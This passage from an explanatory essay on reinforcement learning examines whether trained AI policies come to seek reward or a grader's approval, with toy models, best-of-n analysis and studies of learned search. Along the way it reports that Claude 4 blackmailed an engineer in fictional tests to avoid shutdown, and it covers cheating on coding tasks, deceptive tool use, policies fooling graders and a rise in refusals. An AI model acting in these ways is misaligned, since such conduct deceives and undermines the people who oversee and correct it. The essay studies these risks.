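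A stripped-down version with one environment shows how these parts interact. Let $q$ be the share of attempts that reason about the grader, and let $s_R$ and $s_L$ be the chances of success with and without that reasoning. The expected reward is $q\,s_R+(1-q)\,s_L$. If each of the three quantities is $\sigma$ of its own adjustable number ($\theta$, $u_R$ and $u_L$), following the policy gradient changes those numbers at the rates

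$$\dot\theta=q(1-q)(s_R-s_L),$$
$$\dot u_R=\alpha_R\,q\,s_R(1-s_R),\qquad \dot u_L=\alpha_L\,(1-q)\,s_L(1-s_L),$$

where $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_L$ are the learnabilities. Reasoning about the grader becomes more common only while it is the more successful route. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it, so a rare route learns slowly.

Suppose 1% of attempts reason about the grader and succeed 60% of the time, the rest use the local skill and succeed 20% of the time, and both learnabilities are 1. Because the local skill gets nearly all the practice, its success rate passes 60% when the share of attempts that reason about the grader has barely risen above 1%. That share then declines, even though reward-seeking started out three times as successful.

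Suppose there are $n$ such environments, and each passes on a tenth of its change in $\theta$ to every other, while the skills don't transfer. The habit of reasoning about the grader then spreads $1+0.1(n-1)$ times as fast, but the local skills improve no faster than before. With more than about 540 environments, reward-seeking takes over before the local skills catch up. If reward-seeking starts at 0.1% of attempts instead of 1%, the threshold rises to about 5,400 environments. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in its fuller model, where the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

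The essay also reports simulations of environments with different starting values. More variety again favoured reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills. The model assumes that either route can eventually reach perfect success, that getting better at the local skill doesn't help the reward-seeking route, and that transfers from different environments add up. It trains on all environments at once until nothing changes. The essay calls several of these assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing the model by measuring skills and transfer in small language models.

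An accurate reward model weakens the case that aiming at the grader's approval gives a policy a large starting advantage. Thinking about the grader can reveal exploits if the grader is faulty. Otherwise, it can help only by directing the policy's attention to what the task requires, for example when the instructions are vague.

The essay notes that the same reasoning could apply to patterns other than reward-seeking that help across many environments. A reader's example is arithmetic, which generalizes well without being reward-seeking. Working out what the user wants would be another such skill, and an accurate reward model would reward it everywhere. A variety of environments should therefore favor general motives over narrow ones, but the result doesn't show that the grader's approval would beat the intended goal.

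Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to test arguments like these by measurement. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it across different kinds of reinforcement learning. Measuring these pressures could also help developers find out why an unwanted trait is spreading and change the part of training that causes it. Apollo Research separately reports that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) did not find this effect in the open model Olmo 3.

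### Why further training may not remove it

Approval-seeking is harder to remove than the habit of going right, which developers can remove by adding levels where the coin is elsewhere. Let $\hat r(x,y)$ be a policy's prediction of the score, and suppose the policy always chooses the output with the highest prediction. If its predictions rank the outputs for a prompt as the grader does, no other output would have scored higher. As long as this holds for every prompt the developers add, training never penalizes the policy for its motive, and the share of what the coin game would call distinguishing levels is zero.

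Even when the policy wrongly predicts what the reward model will score highly, training may correct that belief without changing the policy's motive. Suppose the policy expects long summaries to score higher. It can learn from low scores that short ones do better, and go on seeking approval by writing those. For this reason, Redwood Research expects fitness-seekers to adapt to new criteria from few examples.

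The argument explains why approval-seeking would persist, but not why it would arise. An accurate reward model never penalizes a competent policy for having the intended goal either, so the scores give no reason to expect one motive over the other.

Developers could add a penalty separate from the ordinary scores, such as by training against policies that take the reward in honest tests. Redwood Research warns that such a policy might learn to disbelieve the tests, or that this training might favour influence-seekers and schemers, which are harder to notice. Developers who keep the tests out of training can still detect the problem, but must find another way to fix it while competitors keep releasing models.

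### Replies

One reply is that a policy may learn task-specific motives first. Once these earn nearly full reward, reasoning about the grader no longer improves the score, so training does little to reinforce it. Turner doubts that policies become reward optimizers partly because of a similar point about timing. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that developers may use so few kinds of reward function that one motive for each would be enough. But they expect narrow motives to do worse in a new environment, where the policy has no suitable habit yet but can tell what would score well. The strength of the reply therefore depends largely on how often training includes tasks that the policy's existing habits can't handle.

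Thinking about the grader also takes up part of the output, and developers sometimes penalize length, a penalty that *Physics of RL* leaves out. A reader of *Physics of RL* adds that reward-seeking may not be worth learning if the policy still needs the local skill to do the task. For example, a policy that knows the grader rewards correct proofs still has to be able to write one. The same reader points out that one general strategy could take fewer resources than hundreds of separate skills, so reward-seeking isn't always less efficient. A policy could also save time by reusing earlier conclusions about what the grader rewards. If the reward model is accurate, however, the policy could skip thinking about the grader and aim directly at doing the task well. If unused reasoning fades, as in the argument about schemers, reasoning about the grader might fade too.

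Approval-seeking might also be fairly harmless. *Physics of RL*'s author suggests in a reply that a reward-seeker could behave well in a new situation if it asked what a good reward model would reward there. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly thinks it more likely than not that a fitness-seeker would act in deployment much as it did in training. An accurate reward model strengthens this argument, because a policy that correctly predicted the model's scores, and followed them even where nobody computed them, would behave as intended everywhere.

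To do so, the policy would have to keep caring about that hypothetical score and not about whoever can actually reward it. Reflection might change what it cares about. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the original model leaves out how an AI's own deliberation affects its motives. Redwood Research doubts that concepts such as "reward" would stay central to a policy as it considers a wider range of actions.

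The policy would also have to predict the scores correctly outside training, and the evidence from training fits many beliefs about the grader, just as it fits many goals. For example, a policy might believe that the grader rewards whatever code an engineer would call correct. It would then write code that fools the engineer once it could, even if an accurate reward model would have given that code a low score.

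## The view that accurate rewards and broad training are enough in practice

Optimists about accurate rewards accept that scores don't determine a policy's goal, but they think the errors left after broad training will be rare, mild or easy to correct. They expect most mistaken goals to lose reward during training. For example, a policy might believe its grader rewards whatever an engineer would approve. It can keep that belief only until training includes code that fools the engineer. An accurate reward model gives such code a low score, so the policy loses reward by acting on the belief.

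### Errors on trained inputs

Because training uses the policy's own outputs (on-policy sampling), the reward model gets to score the policy's mistakes. Suppose a policy answers one training prompt wrongly with probability $p$ and scores 0, and otherwise scores 1. By the calculation used for the two-rule policy in the coin game, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\dot p=-\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Once errors are rare, the error probability $p$ is roughly $1/(\eta t)$ after $t$ steps on that prompt. With $\eta=1$, the policy errs about once in 1,000 attempts after 1,000 steps. Training pushes in the same way against any proxy goal that leads to wrong answers on training prompts, and such a goal survives only if it agrees with the intended goal on nearly every prompt.

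Training on a model's own outputs may also leave fewer hidden problems. One experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on bad security advice that users had requested for educational purposes. When the advice came from another source, the model gave no misaligned answers on standard tests, but 11.6% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose. When GPT-4.1 had written the advice itself, both rates were zero. However, when the training data lacked the educational framing, training on its own advice made the model more misaligned than training on the other advice did. The experiment did not use an accurate grader, so it offers only indirect support.

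### Concepts from pretraining

The coin agent started from random weights, with no concept of a coin, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about honesty, helpfulness and harm when reinforcement learning begins. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, used this difference to question the comparison with evolution. He argued that evolved creatures had no concept of genetic fitness, so fitness couldn't motivate them directly, but AIs will plausibly have human concepts from which motives can form. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* similarly argues that later training selects from norms the model learned in pretraining.

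If a language model already tends to do what the user wants, it could earn the reward that way, and this could keep it from learning cruder proxies. Old goals similarly blocked new ones in Brown and Young's mazes.

The maths experiment is a counterexample, since Llama 3.1-8B could often find the correct answer but still learned to choose option A. Even if a policy has a concept, training may not make its behaviour depend on it.

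Pretraining also supplies bad examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about AI in the training data can make a model more or less aligned, depending on the text's content. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared models that had only had pretraining with chat models of the same size. In one environment, pretraining alone was not enough to prevent harmful exploitation. The pretrained-only versions of Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 readily learned it, while the chat models showed little or none, probably because safety training had made harmful outputs too rare for reward to reinforce. Whether safety training reduced or increased harmful exploitation depended on the environment's design.

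Confidence in the argument varies widely. *Alignment By Default*, an early statement of it, put the chance of success at about 10%. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso is "fairly convinced", partly because reinforcement learning has produced less reward hacking than he expected. That observation is mostly about how models respond to faulty scores, so it is weak evidence about which goal they learn from correct ones.

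### Correction after deployment

Developers can also keep training a policy on the situations it meets in use. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives this argument a mathematical form in *Low stakes alignment*. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the future if the policy gives output $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as intended from then on. Let $y_t$ be the policy's actual output and $y_t^*$ the output of a policy that behaves as intended. The total loss over $T$ decisions is then

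$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\big].$$

The terms in between cancel because behaving as intended from step $t+1$ is worth exactly $U_t(y_t)$, so the sum gives the total. If a reward model scores outputs by $U_t$, continued reinforcement learning works directly to reduce this sum.

Let $\rho$ be the most that any single output can change the value of the future, and let $k$ be the number of decisions the policy makes before retraining catches up. For learning problems with a convex loss, which have no misleading local optima, a standard result limits the total loss over $T$ decisions to a constant times $\rho k\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per decision shrinks as $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$. With $\rho=1$, $k=100$ and a constant of 1, the average is at most 0.1 over a million decisions and 0.01 over a hundred million. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so Christiano expects a similar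 limit only on heuristic grounds.

The argument still works when new kinds of input appear, because it allows the policy to do badly for a while and then adapt. But it requires $\rho$ to be small. If one decision could destroy everything of value, the limit does not rule out that loss. Christiano uses the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, and treats catastrophes as a separate problem.

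### OpenAI's test of beneficial traits

The best recent evidence for this view comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked whether rewarding good behaviour in some settings improves it in others. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, planning for what could go wrong, and corrigibility, which means staying open to correction and shutdown. A language model wrote realistic conversations, each testing one trait in one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering, along with criteria for scoring the reply. In one conversation, a director wants brighter status lights on a fleet of 620 working robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. A good reply avoids updating the whole fleet just for appearances.

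These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard data. The comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation but trained only on standard data. On new scenarios covering seven of the traits, the model trained partly on these conversations averaged 0.607 and the comparison model averaged 0.406.

The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 independently constructed evaluations of deception, reward hacking, safety, health and related behaviour. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for multiple testing, the model was significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

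Another run used only health conversations for the 5%. That model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations, with an average gain of 11.3 points and one significant decline. Its score for general misalignment rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be due to chance. A model whose added conversations excluded health and science still improved on health evaluations.

The most informative control kept the added conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits improved results on seven. The prompts were the same, so the difference came from the reward scores. What developers reward in a small part of training can therefore change behaviour far outside it.

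The researchers also tested the models under adversarial pressure, adding prompts to play a careless medical adviser or to give disallowed mental health answers. They averaged the scores over five health and mental health evaluations.

| Test (higher is better) | Comparison model | Model trained on beneficial behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks (health-only training) | 0.136 | 0.400 |
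| Avoiding deception in written reasoning (health-only training) | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Health and mental health, ordinary prompt | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| The same, careless medical persona | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| The same, disallowed mental health persona | 0.184 | 0.423 |

A helpful medical persona improved both models about equally, so the trait-trained model had not simply stopped responding to instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The general misalignment score fell by 0.08 for the trait-trained model and by 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. Because of this difference in training, Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any extensive reinforcement learning might have given similar protection.

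Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. On prompts that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.11 on average. But seven of those 20 tested the trained traits, and on the other 13 the average gain was about 0.06, with almost no change for scheming (+0.002) or deceptive reasoning (−0.003).

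The gains were also smaller on realistic inputs. On 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, the average gain was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Some large problems also remained. In tests of deceptive tool use, the misalignment rate was still 67.8%, down from 91.3%.

The study is good evidence that rewarded behaviour can spread widely, but it can't identify the goal behind that behaviour. A policy that values honesty, a policy with many honest habits and a policy that predicts what a grader of honesty would like could all have earned these scores. The researchers suggest that training entrenches a beneficial persona. Their analysis of 13 OpenAI models gives this only modest support, since scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of 0.107. The study also compares two sets of rewards, so it doesn't measure how much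 misbehaviour would remain if every reward were accurate.

### How widely other trained values spread

Anthropic's experience supports both sides. Nearly all of the safety training it gave Claude 4 consisted of chats without tools. In fictional tests where the model acted on its own, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in the safety training, which left the model relying on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction.

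The researchers first tried to fix this with about 10,000 examples of the model resisting similar temptations, but misaligned actions fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. In the most efficient data, the user faced the dilemma and asked the model for advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result of about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Most of these experiments used imitation, although the researchers report similar effects with reinforcement learning.

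Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested how training on one value affects others. They used preference data or imitation to train four base models on each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, one value at a time, and measured the effect on 66 values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how much training on one would affect the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods, which compared the model's internal activity as it applied the values, reached 0.45, out of an achievable maximum of about 0.89. Training on one value does affect others, then, but the values' descriptions give developers little idea of what else will change. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy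 theories.

Results for agents that use tools are also mixed. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), safety gains survived later training for helpfulness, unlike in most earlier work. But the models' original safety training did not seem to carry over well to complex agentic tasks. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found that agents trained to respect limits on their authority also respected them in new tasks and adapted when their permissions expanded.

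### Replies

The most direct reply to the argument from correction is that training corrects errors only on inputs that arise, as Claude's blackmail illustrates. Training on many chats had taught the model to behave well in chats. Developers then found the blackmail and changed the training, as the argument recommends, but they found it in a fictional test where nobody could get hurt.

Continued training can't correct the first serious error if that error is irreversible. Carlsmith accepts that there will probably be a first occasion when an AI could cause a catastrophe, and that its good behaviour has to generalize to that occasion. He would reduce how far that behaviour must generalize by testing a model thoroughly at a fixed level of capability before giving it new options. He also argues that odd behaviour on some unfamiliar inputs needn't be catastrophic. Image classifiers make mistakes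 that no human would, yet they work decently on most new pictures. This is a fair answer to the claim that imperfection alone leads to disaster, but a weaker one if a policy deliberately misleads its testers. Carlsmith agrees that developers would have to rule out such scheming by other means.

Good behaviour on evaluations is also consistent with several goals, including reward-seeking. Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, grants in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but doesn't think this settles the matter. A reader of the essay answers that reinforcement learning would need a lot of selection to overcome the "benign prior" from pretraining. Since even accurate rewards can't distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour in training, the outcome depends on how benign the prior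 is.

### What would change each side's mind

Carlsmith would become more worried if capable models started reasoning that they should take over because they want a world humans would find worthless. Christiano would revise his view if experiments showed that continued training doesn't keep losses as low as the theory suggests. For accurate rewards in particular, the clearest evidence against the optimists would be a broadly trained model that competently pursued a proxy in ordinary use and switched to a new proxy each time developers corrected it.

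Sceptics should soften their view if researchers could predict, before training, how a model would act in unfamiliar situations, and if those predictions held even where the model had good reason to think nobody was scoring it. More high scores on familiar evaluations wouldn't be enough, since a model pursuing a proxy could earn them too. Carlsmith complains that some sceptics treat every alignment failure as evidence and learn nothing from the successes. A sceptic who expects proxies to appear only in rare situations can consistently discount those successes, but should then give some account of which situations those are.

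## Whether a trained policy searches for high reward when it acts

Reinforcement learning searches for weights that score well. The policy it produces may or may not search for high reward when it acts, and the four views differ on this. If reward only reinforces behaviour, a policy mostly repeats and extends what worked in training, and any planning it does aims at things like a clean room or a finished proof. If many goals fit the same rewards, it may plan competently towards a goal that only looked right in training. People who expect policies to aim at the grader's approval predict that a capable policy will compare its options by the score it expects for each, at least on tasks its habits don't cover. Optimists don't need the policy to search for reward, because they expect the behaviour it learned, or the concepts behind it, to carry over to new cases.

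### Direct and amortized optimization

A system can use a reward model $r$ in two ways. In direct optimization, it solves each case afresh. Given an input $x$, it looks for the output

$$y^*(x)=\arg\max_y r(x,y).$$

In amortized optimization, developers first train a policy so that its outputs score well on a set of past inputs $D$:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

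The policy then answers a new input by sampling from $\pi_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)$. This method is called "amortized", a term from accounting, because it optimizes once and reuses the result for every later input. The sampling step uses the weights $\theta^*$ but not $r$.

In the coin game, a direct optimizer with a perfect simulator of every level and an accurate reward model would try out routes in the simulator and take one that reached the coin, wherever it was. It couldn't go right merely out of habit, because it would check every route against the reward model before moving. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained chose its actions using only its weights, without a simulator or reward model to check them against.

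Direct optimization takes a lot of computation and requires a way to predict what each option would lead to. With 30 possible moves per turn, there are 810,000 sequences of four moves. A trained network chooses an action in one pass, without this search or prediction. People seem to do both, acting on habit in familiar situations and planning when a task is new and they have the energy to concentrate.

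With enough computing time, a direct optimizer can find behaviour unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends heavily on the objective. An amortized policy's behaviour in new situations depends instead on how its network generalizes, which is the source of goal misgeneralization.

### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest form of direct optimization for language models is best-of-$n$ sampling. The policy writes $n$ outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Developers can use the same reward model for this as for training, but here the system needs it to choose an output for every new prompt. After reinforcement learning, the policy would produce the same outputs even if developers deleted the reward model.

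Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ outputs from a policy and picks the one the reward model scores highest. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any policy and any $n$, no reward model picks better outputs on average than a perfectly accurate one. Only the order of the scores matters, so the method picks the same output whether it leads by 0.01 or by 10. During training, however, a policy can improve more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a less accurate one.

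In the earlier email example, the policy wrote a poor summary 70% of the time, a fair one 29% and an excellent one 1%. With $n=16$, the user gets a poor summary only if all sixteen summaries are poor, which happens 0.3% of the time. They get a fair one 85% of the time and an excellent one 15%.

The KL divergence measures how far this selection moves the outputs from the original policy. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's outputs that score no higher than a given output. If every output is rare, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a single sample. The best of $n$ samples falls below some value $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is then

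$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=16$, this is $2.77-0.94$, or about 1.84 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Researchers often quoted the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The true value is lower when the policy is likely to write the same output more than once. In the email example, it is about 1.3 nats. For a policy that writes one of two outputs with equal probability, the true value never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is.

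The bound grows slowly, reaching only 5.9 nats at $n=1{,}000$, because sampling $n$ times makes no output more than $n$ times as probable as before. Best-of-$n$ replaces the policy's criterion for choosing an answer, but it can choose only from what the policy writes. After the biased maths training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose option A about 99% of the time. If that rate held on every question, all sixteen samples would choose A on 85% of questions, and even a perfect grader would have nothing else to select.

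Within that limit it works well. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that choosing the best of 16 samples with a learned reward beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. In the paper's comparison of methods across different numbers of samples, a majority vote weighted by the reward did best overall.

### Why run-time search finds errors in the reward model

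A real reward model overrates some outputs, and choosing the output with the highest score favours the overrated ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

Suppose the quality of a policy's outputs is spread evenly between 0 and 1, except that one output in a thousand is worthless. An accurate reward model ranks all the outputs correctly, and a flawed one does the same except that it gives the worthless outputs the top score.

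| Outputs sampled, $n$ | Average quality, accurate reward model | Average quality, flawed reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 31 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

On a test with random outputs, the two reward models would look almost the same. With a thousand samples, there is a 63% chance that at least one worthless output appears and is selected. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-$n$ and similar methods, true quality either moves in one direction as the search gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. In this example, it changes direction at $n=31$.

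*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same pattern in experiments on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where accuracy first rose and then fell as $n$ increased. Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar responses from the scores removed the decline. Another remedy is to pick outputs at random, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots and found only a modest benefit. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses the statistics of extreme values to work out when more samples keep helping and when errors dominate.

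An accurate reward model removes this problem, but a direct optimizer that acts in the world also needs accurate predictions of what its actions will do. *CriticJEPA* (2026) examines a planner that steers a simulated ant through a maze. The planner adjusts its actions for up to 90 steps to bring the predicted result closer to a subgoal. The predicted distance kept improving while the real result stalled, because the search had found actions whose outcomes the model predicted too favourably. A perfect distance measure wouldn't have helped, because the planner was applying it to an inaccurate prediction.

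A policy trained on a flawed reward model can learn to exploit the model's errors, but only those its outputs encounter during training. A system that searches at run time can hit a new error on any new input, so it needs a reward model that is accurate on every candidate it will compare. Given such a reward model, as assumed here, searching with it at run time closes most of the gap between what the reward model measures and what the system pursues, whereas using it only to train a policy leaves that gap open.

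### Systems that combine the two

People who object to Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target usually cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go. Its network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. Before each move, a tree search explores possible continuations, spending more time on moves that the policy favours or that lead to positions with a high predicted value. The engine then plays the move it has visited most. Training adjusts the policy to match the visit counts from the search, and the value to match the final results of the games. This is a form of expert iteration, in which search improves on the network and the network learns to imitate the search.

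The objection is that such a system plainly does search for reward. If the search goes deep enough, it reaches finished games, where the rules fix the result, and errors in the network's estimates stop affecting the outcome of the search. The network only stores the results of earlier searches to make later ones faster. Engines of this type behave accordingly. When they are ahead, they give up pieces or territory if that makes the win more certain, because the reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

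Turner replied that training a network's estimates on reward, and then searching with those estimates, doesn't make the whole system pursue reward. It might pursue something that correlated with reward in training, such as capturing pieces. He accepted that a system would pursue reward if most of its optimization came from searching on the reward itself.

How much of the search runs on reward depends on its depth. For a single agent without an opponent, a search $d$ steps deep chooses the actions that achieve

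$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{d-1}}\;\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\gamma^k r(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^d V(s_d),$$

where $V$ is the learned estimate of all reward after that point. A shallow search relies mostly on $V$, which can generalize wrongly like any other trained network. A deep one relies mostly on $r$. The critics are right about AlphaZero with a long time to think. Their case is weaker for systems that act in the open world, where nobody can supply exact rules or search to the end of the game.

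With search, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which is trained in the same way as AlphaZero, can choose better moves than its policy network does alone. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzle positions in which an intermediate layer of the policy network had found the winning move but the final output ranked another move higher. When they ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on these positions, it gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of its visits. Training on these positions would therefore have given the network the right target, but they had most likely never come up. Given enough search, the full engine found the winning moves. In 97.0% of the positions, comparing the two moves by the network's own value estimate would have been enough to pick the winning one.

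Actor-critic methods such as PPO also learn a value estimate, but they normally use it only to train the policy, which acts without it. By contrast, a Q-learning agent learns an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. This is a one-step search for reward, but it relies on learned estimates. If the coin had always been on the right during training, the agent might have learned high estimates for moving right. If someone then moved the coin, the agent would still take the action with the highest estimate and go the wrong way.

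Language models that reason at length before answering are harder to classify. They can write down several approaches, check them and discard the bad ones, which is a form of run-time search. Sandmann and colleagues describe reinforcement learning on checkable answers as a way of training successful chains of reasoning back into the model, much as AlphaZero's network learns from its search. But when the model reasons for a user, nothing calls the reward model. The model compares its options by some criterion it has learned, which could be correctness, what the user wants or what a grader would like. This comparison may not determine the answer, since some of the models in the maths experiment worked out the right number and still chose A.

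### Evidence of search inside networks

A network can also learn to search without writing anything down. Early evidence came from the policy network of the chess engine Leela, which plays strongly even without the engine's tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the network represents future moves and that its choice in some positions depends on these representations. In positions with a single best line, a simple probe of the network's activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network processes information about moves up to seven ahead and about several lines of play, though this varies greatly with the position.

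Leela learned by imitating a search, so an agent that learned from reward alone offers a cleaner test. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies such an agent, which plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's developers gave it no simulator and no planning algorithm, only a recurrent network that repeats its computation three times before each move.

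The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction in which the agent would next push a box from it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often many moves before the agent followed them. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps at the start of a level. These representations formed at about the same point in training as the agent became able to solve more levels with extra thinking time.

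To test whether the plans caused the behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations to favour the long one. The agent took the long route itself in 90–99% of levels, and pushed a box along it in 56–81%, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of the same size had the same effect in 4–34%. This is strong evidence that the agent acts on its plans.

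In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the algorithm in a similar agent. The network extends pieces of a path forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. An obstacle produces negative activations that spread back along the path and erase it, so another path can take its place. If two paths compete, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other. Removing stored information from the 59 channels that hold the paths caused a 57.6% drop in the solve rate, compared with a 10.5% drop for the 37 other channels.

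These results show that policy gradients and similar methods can produce more than reflexes. They are weaker evidence about how often search emerges. Sokoban strongly rewards planning, since one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and the repeated computation in these networks suits an iterative search. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents optimize a goal internally. A language model's single pass through its layers limits how long it can search, though written reasoning gives it many passes.

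A network may search and still not act on the result. In the 8,648 chess positions, Sandmann and colleagues found that the look-ahead worked much as it does when Leela solves a puzzle. The late layers then overrode it, usually in favour of a quiet, safe move, even though 87.3% of the puzzles required a sacrifice. Reducing the network's emphasis on the opponent's threats recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the positions. Playing safe is a sensible habit in ordinary games, but here it kept the network from playing a move it had correctly calculated. A policy can thus contain search and still behave, in unfamiliar situations, like the bundle of habits that Turner describes.

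### What a learned search is for

A policy that searches internally chooses something like

$$\arg\max_y u(x,y),$$

where $u$ is a criterion that formed during training. It can differ from $r$ as long as it led to high scores on the training inputs.

The Sokoban agent has a harmless version of this mismatch. Its reward function subtracted 0.1 for every step, so a shorter solution received more reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's path activations, which work somewhat like value estimates, don't depend on path length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because the two ends of a short path meet sooner. By exploiting this, the researchers got it to take the longer of two routes. They present the agent as the first clear example of a mesa-optimizer (a network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective) that acts in an environment. The label fits reasonably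 well, although the network has no single place where it scores a complete plan. It searches for a way to get boxes onto targets, which is close to what its designers wanted, and nothing in the analysis suggests that it represents the reward signal.

More search makes a policy better at achieving $u$, whether or not $u$ matches the intended goal. It can also worsen the effects of a small mismatch. Even if the reward model is perfect, $u$ is a learned approximation, so it will overrate some options, and a search that compares many options will tend to find them. As with the flawed reward model, a policy whose criterion wrongly gives the top score to one worthless option in a thousand would look nearly perfect when comparing 16 options at a time, but would choose a worthless one most of the time when comparing a thousand. Training penalizes such choices when they come up on training inputs,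 but a policy that gets more time to think in deployment will search further than it did in training, so it can find overrated options that training never penalized.

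## What a reward model can teach from the policy's own samples

During training, the reward model scores only the outputs the policy generates, so training can't reinforce a good output that never appears. A system that searches at run time can apply its reward model to every option it generates.

Suppose a policy behaves in some excellent way once in a million attempts. The chance that this behaviour appears at least once in 100,000 samples is

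$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 0.095.$$

In more than nine out of ten training runs, then, the reward model never scores the behaviour, and training goes exactly as it would if the reward model gave that behaviour the lowest possible score.

The penalty for moving away from the original policy sets a separate limit. Suppose the excellent behaviour scores 1 point more than everything else and $\beta=0.1$. By the formula for the best KL-regularized policy, its probability rises only to

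$$\frac{10^{-6}\,e^{10}}{1-10^{-6}+10^{-6}\,e^{10}}\approx 0.022.$$

That is 22,000 times as often as before, but still only 2% of the time. Halving $\beta$ would weaken the penalty and raise the 2% to 99.8%, but it wouldn't help the policy find the behaviour in the first place.

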